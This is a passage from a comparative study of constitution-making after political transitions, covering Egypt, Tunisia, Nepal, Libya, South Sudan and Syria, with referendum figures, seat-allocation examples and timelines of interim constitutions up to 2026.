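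By then nearly all the liberal and minority members had walked out. Those who remained approved all 236 articles in a single 17-hour session on 28 and 29 November, and voting in the referendum began about two weeks later. Arato blames the Brotherhood, which could have used its majority to appoint a broad assembly with rules that required consensus. But the Brotherhood had reason to hurry, since each delay gave the generals and judges another chance to dissolve the assembly.

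Millions of Egyptians demonstrated against Morsi on 30 June 2013. On 3 July the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed him and suspended the constitution, which had been in force for six months. In August security forces killed at least 638 people when they broke up two protest camps set up by his supporters. Ten legal experts and then a committee of 50 rewrote the constitution. The Carter Center (2014), an American organisation that observes elections, noted that every party and institution on the committee had supported Morsi's removal. The government declared the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation three weeks before the referendum on the new constitution.

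| Referendum | Turnout | Voted yes | Yes votes as a share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments, March 2011 | 41 percent | 77 percent | 32 percent |
| Constitution, December 2012 | 33 percent | 64 percent | 21 percent |
| Constitution, January 2014 | 39 percent | 98 percent | 37 percent |

The Carter Center complained before the 2014 vote that nobody had said what would happen if the constitution were rejected. Arato thinks the same problem made the 2012 vote unfair, since rejection in either year meant more emergency government, under Morsi in 2012 or the army in 2014. Low turnout alone did not doom these constitutions. Poland's 1997 constitution also passed on low turnout, and its opponents were soon governing under it. Egypt's liberals had no prospect of doing the same in 2012, when there was no parliament and Morsi had put himself beyond the courts, and neither did the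 Brotherhood in 2014. Sisi became president that June. The 2014 constitution kept the army's budget as a single figure and required the SCAF to approve the choice of defence minister for two presidential terms, so the generals obtained by coup much of what the protesters of 2011 had refused them.

### Tunisia: an election law negotiated before the vote

When Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, his prime minister, Mohamed Ghannouchi, declared himself acting president. Lawyers objected, and the Constitutional Council ruled that the speaker of the lower house, Fouad Mebazaa, should take over until a presidential election within sixty days. *Framing the Future* (Kuhn 2015) describes why this plan failed. Opponents of the old regime did not trust an election run by Ben Ali's ministers, and on 20 January a coalition of them began to demand a constituent assembly. Ghannouchi had also appointed a commission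 of lawyers, led by Yadh Ben Achour, to reform the constitution, and its members soon concluded that a fair election within sixty days was impossible.

In February Mebazaa signed a decree that turned the commission into a much larger body, usually called the High Authority, which included parties, trade unions and civil organisations. Ghannouchi resigned at the end of the month, and in March Mebazaa suspended the old constitution and promised an elected assembly to write a new one. Like Arato's round tables, the High Authority had no mandate and limited itself mostly to the rules for the first free vote. Unlike them, it shut out the old regime. It barred anyone who had served in Ben Ali's government or ruling party in the previous ten years from standing for election, as Ahram Online's *Tunisia to give women candidates parity with men* reports. Poland's negotiators could not have risked such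 a ban, because the communists still had an army behind them. In Tunisia the army had not tried to save Ben Ali, and a court dissolved his party in March.

The High Authority's most important decision was how to turn votes into seats. In a district with eight seats and 100,000 votes, for example, the largest party might win 37,000 votes, the next five 10,000, 8,000, 7,000, 6,000 and 5,000, and tiny lists the rest.

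- Tunisia used the Hare quota, under which 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 votes earn a seat. The largest party has two full quotas and 12,000 votes left over. Nobody else has a full quota, so the other six seats go to the six largest leftovers, one to the largest party and one to each of the next five. The largest party gets three seats.
- Under the D'Hondt method, officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the eight highest results win seats. The largest party's results are 37,000, 18,500, 12,333, 9,250 and 7,400, and all five are among the top eight. It gets five seats.

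In Tunisia's election of 23 October 2011, the Islamist party Ennahda won 37 percent of the vote and 89 of the 217 seats. Underwood and colleagues report a calculation that the D'Hondt method of allocating seats would have given it 69 percent of them, enough to adopt a constitution alone.

### The missed year and the crisis of 2013

Five weeks before Tunisia's election, all but one of the parties in the High Authority signed a pledge to finish the constitution within a year, according to Carter Center (2012). The decree that called the election set the same limit. But the new assembly considered itself sovereign and left the deadline out of the short law on provisional powers that it passed in December. This law, which Tunisians called the "little constitution", divided power among a president, a prime minister and the assembly. It also required two-thirds of the members to adopt the final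 text. If two attempts failed, the text would go to a referendum.

Tunisia's interim constitution was written after the election by the people it would bind. Ennahda governed with two secular parties, whose leaders became president of the republic and speaker of the assembly.

Tunisia's assembly began drafting in February 2012 but did not finish a constitution that year, partly because of how it worked. According to openDemocracy's *Tunisia’s new constitution*, members argued over the wording of parliamentary procedure more than a year before they decided whether the system would be presidential or parliamentary, and then had to redo much of the work. Each party had committee seats in proportion to its size, so Ennahda dominated the committee that combined the drafts. Ennahda gave up its demand to name Islamic law as a source of legislation, but disputes over religion and the position of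 women continued through four drafts.

Gunmen murdered two left-wing politicians in 2013, Chokri Belaid in February and Mohamed Brahmi on 25 July, three weeks after Egypt's coup. Dozens of members walked out of the assembly, and its speaker suspended its work. Opposition leaders called for its dissolution, arguing that its mandate had run out when it missed its deadline.

Four organisations, known as the Quartet, offered to mediate: the Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT), the employers' association, the bar association and the Human Rights League. They persuaded the parties to sign a road map for what became the National Dialogue. Under the road map, a government without party members would replace the one led by Ennahda, the assembly would set up an election commission, and the parties would revise the draft of June 2013. The assembly's new Consensus Committee gave every group equal weight,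 whatever its number of seats, and members changed their rules so that they had to consider its agreements. On 26 January 2014 they adopted the constitution by 200 votes to 12, with four abstentions, so no referendum was necessary.

The unelected Quartet had rescued Tunisia's elected assembly. Kuhn infers that one election may not show what a society can agree on, and that even elected drafters should include groups that lost. South Africa's ANC, which held almost two-thirds of the seats, similarly concluded that it should include the National Party. But the Quartet could put pressure on every party only because none had the votes to go ahead alone.

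### The court that never opened

The 2014 constitution created a Constitutional Court of twelve judges, four chosen by the president, four by parliament and four by a judicial council. The court was due within a year of the first parliamentary election, but there was no consequence for missing the deadline. Carter Center (2015) recommended setting it up. Parliament's candidates needed the votes of two-thirds of its members, and by 2021 it had elected just one judge. The two-thirds rule had forced the parties to compromise in 2014, when the country was in crisis and mediators were pressing them. In calmer years it let each party block the others' candidates with few consequences, much as Hungary's demanding rules had done in the 1990s.

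The gap mattered because Article 80 allowed the president to take "any measures" if there was imminent danger. Soon after the constitution was adopted, openDemocracy warned that the clause was open to abuse and that the courts would be crucial in restraining the president. The article required parliament to remain in session and, after thirty days, allowed its members to ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency still existed.

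Tunisians elected Kais Saied, a retired lecturer in constitutional law, as president in 2019. In 2021 parliament voted to make it easier to elect judges to the Constitutional Court, which still did not exist. Saied refused to sign the law because the deadline for creating the court had expired years before. On 25 July, amid a severe Covid wave and protests against the government, he invoked emergency powers under Article 80 of the constitution, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. There was no court that could end the emergency. In September he began to rule by decree, and in March 2022 he dissolved parliament.

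The 2014 constitution allowed amendments only with the approval of two-thirds of parliament and a review by the Constitutional Court. Saied ignored this procedure and appointed a committee to draft a new constitution. He then published a text so different from the committee's draft that the committee's head disowned it. The published text greatly increased the president's powers. The referendum of 25 July 2022 required no minimum turnout. About 30 percent of registered voters took part, and 95 percent voted yes.

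Kuhn interviewed Saied in 2015 and cites the conversation to support the point that politicians often invoke the people's constituent power to justify breaking with the existing legal order. Saied later did this, claiming for himself the authority that Sieyès had claimed for an assembly.

The collapse of Tunisia's constitution weakens the case for relying on good procedure. *Constitutions, Civil Society, and Democratization in the Arab World*, an academic study of the uprisings, argues that an inclusive process produces a democratic constitution, which in turn produces democracy. Tunisia was the study's main example of success. The constitution did allow several free elections and a peaceful change of president. But politicians' broad support for it in 2014 did not give the public a reason to defend it seven years later, after years of unemployment and short-lived governments.

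### What the order of steps explains

The order of steps explains less about the electoral balance than it first seems to. In the first round of Egypt's parliamentary election, the Freedom and Justice Party won 37 percent of the party-list vote, the same share as Ennahda won in Tunisia. But a second Islamist party, the ultraconservative Nour, took another 24 percent. Egypt's Islamists could therefore choose the drafters without anyone's help, whereas Ennahda needed secular partners even to form a government. Negotiating first mattered for Tunisia's seat formula, which the parties settled before a free election had shown how strong each was. Arato also thinks Egypt's election rules were not much less proportional than Tunisia's, and looked worse because the generals had made them and one party had gained.

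The difference between the armies is harder to attribute to procedure. Egypt's generals had governed through former officers since the 1950s, ran large businesses and received $1.3 billion a year in American aid. Sayigh argues that they wanted above all to stay beyond the reach of the law and of elected governments. They would have had the same interests and weapons if the constitution had come first. Tunisia's army was small and left politics to civilians in 2011. This did not protect parliament in 2021, when soldiers obeyed an elected president and kept its members out of the building.

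Tunisia also had mediators that Egypt lacked. The UGTT could stop much of the economy with a strike and was not competing for seats, so the parties had reason to listen. Egypt's official union federation had been an arm of the state for decades. According to *Constitutions, Civil Society, and Democratization in the Arab World*, Egypt may even have had more people taking part in its constitutional debates than Tunisia, but they had less effect on the text. Personal contacts also helped in Tunisia, where Kuhn traces talks between Islamist and secular opponents of Ben Ali back to at least 2005. By August 2013 Ennahda had also watched Egypt's army overthrow the Brotherhood, which made giving up the government look less risky than keeping it and probably contributed to Tunisia's compromise.

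Arato's explanation is that Egypt chose the wrong sequence. He thinks that an interim constitution negotiated by all sides, then elections, then a final text would have met both camps' concerns, and that nobody seemed to see this. Yet by his own account the full sequence needs a deadlock between the old rulers and their opponents, and Egypt had none in early 2011. The generals had taken over the government within hours of Mubarak's fall, and the Brotherhood expected to win an early vote. The young activists who most needed a negotiation had no way to force one. Arato replies that founders who cannot follow the whole model can still use parts of it, such as inclusive talks on the election law, as he believes Tunisia did. But this too depends on whether the strongest party is willing to negotiate. The generals came closest to negotiating in November 2011, when protesters made them retreat on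 the Selmi document, but the parliamentary election began that same month and the Brotherhood had little reason to wait.

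## Nepal: two assemblies and eight years under an interim constitution

Tunisia's elected assembly missed a one-year deadline but finished its constitution in a little over two years. Nepal's first constituent assembly was given two years to write one, sat for four, and never voted on a draft. Nepalis lived under an interim constitution from January 2007 until September 2015, when a second assembly adopted a final one. During those years the Maoist rebels, who had fought the state for a decade, became an ordinary political party. The minorities who had hoped for the most from a new constitution got less than they had expected in 2007.

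### The peace deal and the interim constitution

The Maoists launched an insurgency against Nepal's monarchy in 1996, and more than 13,000 people died in the war. Malagodi writes in *Nepal's Constitutional Crisis* that by 2001 their main condition for talks had become a constitution drafted by elected representatives. The other parties accepted the idea after King Gyanendra took direct control of the government in 2005. Seven of them allied with the Maoists, and mass protests in April 2006 forced the king to recall parliament.

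On 21 November 2006 the government and the Maoists signed the Comprehensive Peace Agreement. Nearly 20,000 Maoist fighters moved into camps, where the UN monitored their weapons, and the parties agreed to elect a constituent assembly. The parties took more than five years to settle what would happen to the fighters. The Nepali Congress, the oldest of the large parties, did not want to finish the constitution while the Maoists still had an army.

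The interim constitution took effect on 15 January 2007. It replaced the constitution of 1990 and left the king without powers. According to Peace Accords Matrix, it also set up an interim parliament of 330 members that included the Maoists. Two-thirds of the members present could amend the constitution, and they soon did so on behalf of people the negotiators had left out.

The first were the Madhesis, who live in the southern plains and have close ties of language and family with people across the Indian border. In the preamble, reproduced in Constitute Project's *Nepal 2006 (rev. 2012)*, the drafters pledged to restructure the state to solve problems of "class, ethnicity, region and gender", but they had not mentioned federalism. Madhesi activists burned copies of the text. Weeks of deadly protest followed, and that spring parliament promised a federal system and more seats for the plains.

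A second amendment, in June 2007, allowed parliament to remove the king by a two-thirds vote if he obstructed the election. The third, in December, was a concession to the Maoists, who had left the government to demand an immediate republic. It declared Nepal a republic, subject to confirmation by the assembly at its first meeting, and increased the number of assembly seats filled from party lists. Parliament had made six amendments by January 2009, and four later ones extended the assembly's term.

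After two postponements, Nepalis voted for the assembly in April 2008. They filled 240 of its 601 seats in single-member districts and 335 from party lists, which had to include set shares of women, Madhesis, indigenous peoples and Dalits (the lowest castes). The cabinet named the other 26 members. The Maoists won 220 seats, twice as many as any other party but far short of the two-thirds needed to adopt a constitution. On 28 May the assembly abolished the monarchy by 560 votes to 4. It also served as the country's parliament, as South Africa's assembly had.

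### The dispute over provinces

Men from the high castes of the hills had dominated the Nepali state for more than two centuries. Madhesis, Tharus (an indigenous people of the plains) and Janajatis (the indigenous peoples, most of them in the hills) saw federalism as a way to end this. They wanted provinces drawn and named according to identity, so that each large group would govern somewhere. In 2010 an assembly committee proposed fourteen provinces on roughly these lines, and suggested that the main group in each should have first claim on the top provincial post for two terms.

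Congress and the other large established party, the Communist Party of Nepal (Unified Marxist–Leninist), or UML, wanted fewer provinces, with hills and plains combined. They argued that Nepal's peoples are so intermingled that most of the proposed provinces would have no majority group, and that naming a province after one people would make the others feel like outsiders. They also feared that a single province along the whole Indian border might secede. The excluded groups suspected that these arguments also served the interests of the parties' hill-caste leaders, and they were probably right.

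Once federalism had been promised, every group wanted its own map of the provinces, and these maps conflicted. Many Madhesi leaders wanted one province across the plains, which the Tharus rejected because they would be a minority in it. The parties also disagreed about whether to have an elected president or a prime minister chosen by parliament. They could bargain over that among themselves, but party leaders could not be sure that their own members would follow them on provinces.

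### Four extensions and the Supreme Court

Article 64 of the interim constitution gave the assembly two years from its first meeting. It allowed up to six months more only if a state of emergency prevented the members from finishing. There was no emergency, so the members, sitting as parliament, amended the article.

| Amendment | Extension | New end of term |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth, May 2010 | One year | May 2011 |
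| Ninth, May 2011 | Three months | August 2011 |
| Tenth, August 2011 | Three months | November 2011 |
| Eleventh, November 2011 | Six months | 27 May 2012 |

Lawyers challenged the extensions because Assembly members were voting to prolong their own terms. In May 2011 the Supreme Court held that members could extend the term only out of real necessity, but it did not annul the earlier extensions. The members took this as approval and extended the term twice more. The third challenge led to the Court's ruling of 25 November 2011 in the *Constitution Assembly Case*.

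The assembly's officials defended the extensions by citing progress in settling disputes. Its committees had left 210 points unresolved, and party leaders had settled 132 of them by the end of 2010. Another 78 points about the structure of the state were added, but further talks had reduced the number unsettled to 47. The officials blamed the delay on changes of government and the slow peace process.

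The judges replied that the assembly had revised its timetable eleven times and that its members had behaved more like a parliament, making and unmaking governments. They held that necessity could not excuse problems the members had created themselves. They allowed one last extension of no more than six months. After that the assembly's term would end automatically, and the government was to prepare for a referendum, a new election or some other arrangement the constitution allowed.

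The judges refused to choose among these, calling the choice "purely a political issue". But the government had already told them that the interim constitution did not provide for a second election, so holding one would require an amendment. Only parliament could pass an amendment, and parliament would cease to exist when the assembly did. The petitioners thought the existing article on elections could be used again. The question was still unsettled when parliament ended.

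In mid-May 2012 the main parties agreed on eleven provinces but put off naming them. Madhesi and Janajati politicians rejected the plan within days. The government then proposed a fifth extension, and The Hindu reported that Chief Justice Khil Raj Regmi had blocked it with an interim order. On the night of 27 May the Maoist prime minister, Baburam Bhattarai, called an election for November, and the assembly expired.

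The deal had collapsed before the judges acted, although some politicians blamed the court for stopping them when they were close to agreement. They had left the question of provinces until the last two weeks of a four-year term. Iraq's drafters finished without Sunni Arab support under American pressure to meet a deadline, but Nepal's had far longer and still had not won over the Madhesis.

### A second assembly by agreement

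Nepal now had a caretaker government and no legislature. The opposition would not contest an election that Bhattarai supervised, and President Ram Baran Yadav would not sign election decrees without the parties' agreement, so no election was held in November 2012.

In March 2013 the main parties agreed to hand the government to somebody neutral and chose Regmi, the chief justice who had written the 2011 ruling and blocked the last extension. His cabinet of retired officials had one task, to hold the election. To make this lawful, the president changed a long list of articles under a clause that let him remove "difficulties" in applying the constitution. Parliament was supposed to approve such orders, but none existed at the time. At the 2011 hearing, an advocate had made a similar argument, that the head of state could decree an election once the assembly had expired. Many lawyers objected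 to a sitting chief justice running the government, and the arrangement blurred the separation of powers. The arrangement worked because every large party preferred it to continued deadlock.

Nepalis elected the second assembly on 19 November 2013, almost eighteen months after the first had ended. Congress won 196 of the 575 elected seats, the UML 175 and the Maoists only 80. The Maoists alleged fraud but took their seats. By then the army had absorbed about 1,400 of their fighters and the rest had gone home, so the party had little military force left to use as a threat.

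### The earthquake and the sixteen points

The parties promised a constitution by January 2015 and missed that date too. Then earthquakes in April and May killed nearly 9,000 people. On 8 June four party leaders signed a sixteen-point agreement to finish quickly. Malagodi points out that they represented four of the thirty-one parties in the assembly. The leaders agreed on a parliamentary government and a mixed electoral system, and postponed deciding the names and boundaries of the provinces until after the constitution was in force. This removed the obstacle that had defeated the first assembly.

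The earthquake gave the leaders a reason to hurry, because the public was angry at the slow relief effort and wanted a working government. Party interests also help explain the deal. Congress and the UML together held nearly two-thirds of the elected seats, so they needed only one more sizeable partner. The UML's leader, K. P. Sharma Oli, expected to become prime minister once the constitution was in force. The Maoists could return to government by joining him, which they did that October.

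On 19 June a Supreme Court judge ordered the parties not to postpone creating the provinces, because the interim constitution required the assembly itself to decide the structure of the state. Politicians accused the court of overreaching, and the drafters continued their work. In August, however, the leaders drew boundaries, first for six provinces and then for seven. Only one of the seven lay wholly in the plains. The rest of the plains went to provinces where people from the hills had more weight, and Tharu leaders saw their homeland in the west divided.

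Protest spread across the south. On 24 August a crowd at Tikapur, in the far west, killed eight police officers, and in the following weeks police shot dozens of demonstrators. Nepal News' *Everything You Need to Know About Nepal’s Constitutional Amendment Debate* (2026) puts the death toll at 57 or more. India's foreign secretary flew to Kathmandu to ask the leaders to wait for the Madhesi parties, but the leaders refused. In the September vote 507 of the 598 members approved the constitution and 25 opposed it, while the Madhesi parties stayed away. When the president proclaimed the constitution on 20 September, people in Kathmandu celebrated and people in the plains burned tyres.

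A blockade at the Indian border, which many Nepalis believed India supported, then cut off fuel and medicine until February 2016. In January 2016 parliament amended the constitution to make population the main basis for drawing constituencies and to improve the representation of Madhesis and Tharus, but it did not change the provincial boundaries.

### What the delay gained and what it cost

Zulueta-Fülscher credits the long process with keeping political disputes from turning violent. That claim is too strong, since dozens of people had just died when she was writing in October 2015. It does hold for the war, which did not resume. By her count, 14 of the 18 to 20 conflict-affected countries that adopted interim constitutions after 1990 either relapsed into fighting or never stopped. Nepal's Maoists won one election, lost the next badly and did not return to war. Their leader, Pushpa Kamal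 Dahal, has been prime minister three times. Mistakes in a constitution forced through in 2010, while his fighters were still in their camps, would have been much more dangerous.

Groups lost ground as their bargaining power faded. In 2007 and 2008 the Maoists had an army, the Madhesis could close the roads to India, and the other parties needed both. By 2015 the Maoists had disarmed and split, and the Madhesi parties had broken into factions, so the two established parties could put much of what they had wanted from the start into the constitution. Party lists had filled 58 percent of the assembly's elected seats, but under the new constitution they fill 40 percent of the lower house. Women's groups complained that children of a Nepali mother and a foreign father still had no equal right to citizenship. Malagodi quotes the researcher Seira Tamang, who thought the 2015 draft had retreated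 from the interim constitution and overwritten the first assembly's more progressive drafts.

The large parties can answer that a free election gave them the seats to do this. They also kept the republic, secularism and federalism itself, none of which was in the 1990 constitution. This is a fair defence of the result in general, but it is weaker on the provinces, because federalism had been a promise to particular people and the leaders settled the map while those people's representatives were outside the chamber.

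### The uprising of 2025 and the new demands

In September 2025 Oli's government banned 26 social media platforms. Young Nepalis, already angry about corruption and unemployment, protested, and at least 76 people died on 8 and 9 September. Protesters burned the parliament and the Supreme Court, and Oli resigned. On 12 September President Ramchandra Paudel appointed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, prime minister and dissolved the House of Representatives, with an election due within six months.

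The constitution reserves the premiership for members of the House, and Karki was not a member. The Kathmandu Post (2025) counted 16 petitions against her appointment and the dissolution of the House, and the court declined to stop her government while it considered them. For the second time in twelve years, Nepalis had resolved a constitutional impasse by agreeing on a neutral jurist to lead the government. Karki held the election on 5 March 2026 and handed over power.

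At the constitution's tenth anniversary, she said the uprising came partly from a failure to live up to it. Pradhan (2026), in *Institutional vacuum and communal fracture*, blames the constitution itself, arguing that foreign advisers assembled it from models unsuited to Nepal and that its defects are beyond repair. He has a point about the unclear division of powers between levels of government, but federalism came from protest in the plains before any adviser's model. Bhattarai (2026), in *Constitution Amendment or Constitutional Rewriting*, notes that constitutional reform was not originally on the protesters' agenda. The election also undermined the common complaint that the electoral system makes a single-party majority impossible, since the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), a new party led into government by Balendra Shah, won 182 of the 275 seats.

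Shah's government set up a task force on amendments under one of his advisers, a former filmmaker with no legal background. Congress refused to join, and most of the other parties withdrew. Dulal and Mahara (2026), in *Task force submits sweeping amendment proposals, but consensus elusive*, report that the paper it delivered in July compiled suggestions touching 245 of the constitution's 308 articles, without recommending any of them. Shah said that the amendment process was not starting yet. The parties want very different things:

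| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| RSP | Directly elected executive, fully proportional parliament, ministers from outside parliament |
| Congress and UML | Keep parliamentary government, federalism and the mixed electoral system |
| Nepali Communist Party (the Maoists and allies) | Directly elected president, fully proportional parliament |
| Madhesi parties | Provinces based on identity, with more power |
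| Rastriya Prajatantra Party | Restore the monarchy and the Hindu state, abolish the provinces |

An amendment needs two-thirds of the members of each house, and the RSP had no seats in the upper house, the National Assembly, when it took office. Congress has 24 of the 59 seats there, enough to block any amendment on its own. The new majority therefore adopted a House rule that would let two-thirds of both houses sitting together pass an amendment. Blocking one would then take 112 of the 334 members, instead of 20 in the upper house. Congress members challenged the rule in the Supreme Court, which suspended it in September 2026 until it reaches a verdict. According to The Kathmandu Post's *If the Constitution were to be amended today* (2026), this left parliament with no working procedure for amendments.

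In July, the International Commission of Jurists' *Nepal* (2026), a statement issued jointly with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, warned of reported pressure on the court's sitting justices to resign or face impeachment. If the court strikes down the rule, the RSP will have to bargain with Congress or win upper-house seats of its own. Provincial and local officeholders choose almost all of that house's members, so the local and provincial elections due in 2027 matter more to the constitution's future than the task force's paper.

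## Libya, South Sudan and Syria: interim texts without a final constitution

Libya and South Sudan adopted interim constitutions in 2011 and still have no final ones, whereas Nepal replaced its interim constitution after eight years. Syria's interim constitution dates only from March 2025, but by late November 2026 nobody had announced who would write the final one. In Libya, South Sudan and Syria, the people who would have to start or approve the final constitution hold office under the interim one.

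### Libya: a one-year plan

The National Transitional Council, the rebel leadership in Benghazi, issued a Constitutional Declaration on 3 August 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi still held Tripoli. Article 30 contained a timetable that would begin when the Council declared the country liberated, which it did that October:

1. Within 240 days, Libyans would elect a General National Congress of 200 members, and the Council would dissolve.
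2. Within 30 days of its first meeting, the Congress would appoint a government and a separate body to draft a constitution.
3. The drafters would have 60 days.
4. Once the Congress had approved the draft, a referendum would follow within 30 days. The draft needed two-thirds of the votes, and if it failed, the drafters had 30 days to revise it.
5. Elections under the new constitution would follow within about seven months.

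The plan allowed about a year from the Congress's first meeting to the final elections. It did not cover what would happen if the drafters missed their deadline.

Libyans elected the Congress on 7 July 2012, less than three weeks late, but by then the plan for the drafting body had changed twice. The west of the country had half the seats in the Congress, and many people in the east, where the uprising had begun, expected westerners to control the constitution too. In March 2012 the Council therefore set the number of drafters at 60, with 20 each from the west, the east and the south. Libya had used the same formula for the assembly that wrote its 1951 constitution. The formula heavily favoured the south, where fewer than one Libyan in ten lives. Easterners were still not satisfied, because the Congress would choose the drafters. Armed groups closed oil terminals in the east, and on 5 July,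 two days before the election, the Council decided to let voters choose the drafters instead.

This met the eastern complaint but caused a long delay. Members of the Congress disputed the change, and in February 2013 the Supreme Court struck it down because the Council had not followed the proper voting procedure. The Congress then adopted direct elections itself. Voters chose the drafters in February 2014, nineteen months after the Council's decision. About half a million people voted, compared with some 1.7 million in 2012. The Amazigh, a Berber-speaking minority, boycotted the vote because the rules did not require their consent on questions such as language.

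### The split of 2014 and the draft of 2017

The drafters first met in April 2014, when the rest of the transition was already failing. Many Libyans believed that the Congress's mandate had ended in February, but its members had voted to stay on. After protests they agreed to an election, held in June, for a new parliament, the House of Representatives. Islamists and their allies, who had been strong in the Congress, did badly. In August militias allied with them captured Tripoli. The House met in Tobruk, in the far east, and some members of the old Congress reconvened in the capital.

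In November 2014 the Supreme Court in Tripoli invalidated the constitutional amendment that had provided for the House's election. The House said the judges had ruled under threat from the militias. Both parliaments could now claim that the interim constitution supported them, the House because it had been elected and the Congress because of the court's ruling. A UN-brokered agreement in December 2015 recognised the House as the legislature and created a second chamber, the High Council of State, from former members of the Congress. It required the two chambers to agree on the most important laws, including those on a referendum and elections.

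Libya's drafters kept working through the civil war and adopted a text on 29 July 2017, with 43 of the 44 members present in favour. Supporters of eastern autonomy disliked it, as did minority leaders whose representatives had stayed away. Its rules on dual nationality and military service seemed likely to keep Khalifa Haftar, the commander of the main forces in the east, from running for president. A local court suspended the result until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2018 that administrative courts could not hear the case.

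Late in 2018 the House passed a law requiring the draft to win a majority in each of the three regions and two-thirds of the national vote. Any region could have blocked it, as any three provinces could have in Iraq. Haftar attacked Tripoli in April 2019, and the referendum never took place. Libya had a separate drafting body, so its drafters were not also running the country, which avoided a problem that troubled the assemblies of East Timor and Nepal. They finished the draft but needed the two chambers' permission to put it to the voters.

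### Libya in 2026

Libya's politicians have since concentrated on elections. They planned a national vote for December 2021 and then postponed it indefinitely, which deepened the split between the government in Tripoli and the eastern authorities backed by the House and Haftar (allAfrica, *Libya's Political Process Regains Momentum, but Window for Action Is Narrowing*, 2026). The UN envoy, Hanna Tetteh, presented a new road map in August 2025. Its three pillars are rules for presidential and parliamentary elections, a single government, and a structured dialogue (Xinhua, *UN envoy calls for political will to advance Libya's political process*, 2026), and they do not include a final constitution.

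On 30 August 2026 the rival camps agreed to hold presidential and parliamentary elections within two years under one government. allAfrica's *UN Hails Libya Election Deal* (2026) reports that they also settled two disputes that had blocked a vote for years, one over how to represent all three regions on the board of the elections commission and the other over a rule that made the success of the parliamentary election depend on the presidential one. Tetteh had brought the two chambers, the Tripoli government and Haftar's command into one negotiation, instead of dealing with the two chambers separately. She warned that trust remained fragile.

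If the deal holds, Libyans will elect a president and a parliament under an interim text that rebels wrote during a war and politicians have amended more than a dozen times. The new parliament would then have to decide whether to revive the 2017 draft.

### South Sudan: a constitution promised before the vote

South Sudan's transitional constitution took effect on 9 July 2011, the day the country became independent. It was largely a revision of the constitution under which the south had governed itself within Sudan since 2005. A committee dominated by the ruling Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM) made the revisions. The new text gave the president, Salva Kiir, the power to dismiss elected state governors in a crisis. He used it twice in 2013, in Lakes and Unity states, and did not hold the replacement elections that the constitution required within sixty days.

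A review commission was to prepare a permanent constitution within a year. Its deadline slipped to the end of 2014, and by then Kiir's forces were at war with those of his former deputy, Riek Machar. In their second peace agreement, signed in September 2018, the two sides promised to complete a permanent constitution within two years of the start of a new transition, in time to govern the elections at its end. Machar's party was the weaker side and could expect Kiir to win a vote, so it wanted limits on the winner's power in place first, as the National Party had in South Africa.

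The new unity government took office in February 2020, so the constitution was due in early 2022. South Sudan has never held a national election, and each delay has also prolonged the transitional constitution:

| Election due | Who postponed it | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | Parliament, by extending its own term and the president's | Mid-2018 |
| Mid-2018 | Parliament, in the same way | 2021, later replaced by the peace agreement's dates |
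| December 2022 | The parties to the peace agreement | December 2024 |
| December 2024 | The parties to the peace agreement | December 2026 |
| 22 December 2026 | The election commission | 11 February 2027 |

Before the latest delay, South Sudan's government had changed the peace agreement so that the vote could go ahead under the transitional constitution. The European Union objected at a consultation in Juba on 19 August 2026, where Lothar Jascke, the deputy head of its mission, called the decision "disappointing and regrettable" (Lasuba, 2026, *EU voices regret over constitution delay as govt pledges post-election process*). He said that the government had not consulted the constitutional review commission, although the agreement required it to. He added that unless the government corrected the procedure, the country would be in "a legal limbo" and there would be doubt about the elections.

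The minister of cabinet affairs, Martin Elia Lomuro, replied that drafting would continue under the elected government after the vote and that the result would still become the country's permanent constitution. He urged people to take part and speak without fear.

Lomuro did not really answer the complaint about procedure, and his promise also has a weakness. An elected government would have a better mandate to write a constitution than the unelected parties of 2018. But those parties had agreed to write the rules before anyone won, and the government dropped this condition after its main rival, Machar, had lost most of his power. Police put Machar under house arrest in March 2025, and he is on trial for treason and murder, which he denies. A caretaker administration replaced the unity government in September 2026. If Kiir's party wins the election, it can write the permanent constitution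 largely alone.

On 14 November, the day voter registration was supposed to begin, South Sudan's election commission postponed the country's first national elections again, to February 2027. A day earlier its chairman had announced that registration would open on time at 3,161 centres. The commission gave no reason in its new timetable, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026), an Associated Press report, though insecurity and a lack of money had already raised doubts about the vote. Ncube (2026), in *South Sudan Party Challenges Vote Delay*, reports that an opposition party, USAP, complained that the commission had cited no law for the move and demanded an answer within seven days. The 2018 agreement set the election for sixty days before the end of the transition, which the parties had extended to February 2027, but the new date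 leaves less than three weeks.

### Syria: five years under one man's declaration

Syrian rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The following month a meeting of rebel commanders named Sharaa president and scrapped the old constitution. He appointed a small committee of legal experts, who drafted a Constitutional Declaration in less than two weeks. Sharaa signed it on 13 March 2025. It set a five-year transition, to end with a permanent constitution and elections held under it.

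Libya's Declaration had at least listed the steps to a final constitution. Syria's did not name a drafting body, a method of choosing one or a date for it to start. It was much more precise about the president's powers:

- He appoints and dismisses ministers. Parliament can question them but cannot vote them out.
- He names a third of the members of parliament and the committee that supervises the choice of the rest.
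- He appoints all seven judges of the Supreme Constitutional Court.
- He can declare a state of emergency for three months with the approval of a National Security Council whose members he chooses. Only an extension needs parliament's consent.
- Amendments need two-thirds of parliament, but only after he has proposed them.

The drafters argued that a ruined country needed a leader who could act quickly. They also included a long list of rights and made the international human rights treaties Syria has ratified part of the text. But a citizen who thinks the president has violated these rights must rely on judges the president appointed.

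Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria's president finalizes first post-Assad parliament* describes how the president influenced the selection of the People's Assembly. Sharaa appointed an electoral commission, which appointed the local committees that began choosing two-thirds of the 210 members in October 2025. He named the other 70 himself on 1 July 2026, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and the assembly first met on 12 July. The UN called the creation of the assembly and the constitutional court an important milestone.

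Some news reports in July, including Dunya News' *Syrian transitional parliament holds first session* (2026), said the new assembly would draft the constitution. But on 27 August, the UN's deputy envoy, Claudio Cordone, told the Security Council that the drafting process was "yet to be specified" and that starting it was urgent (*Briefing to the Security Council*, 2026). His predecessor had already called the drafting "a foundational task" in November 2025 (UN Web TV).

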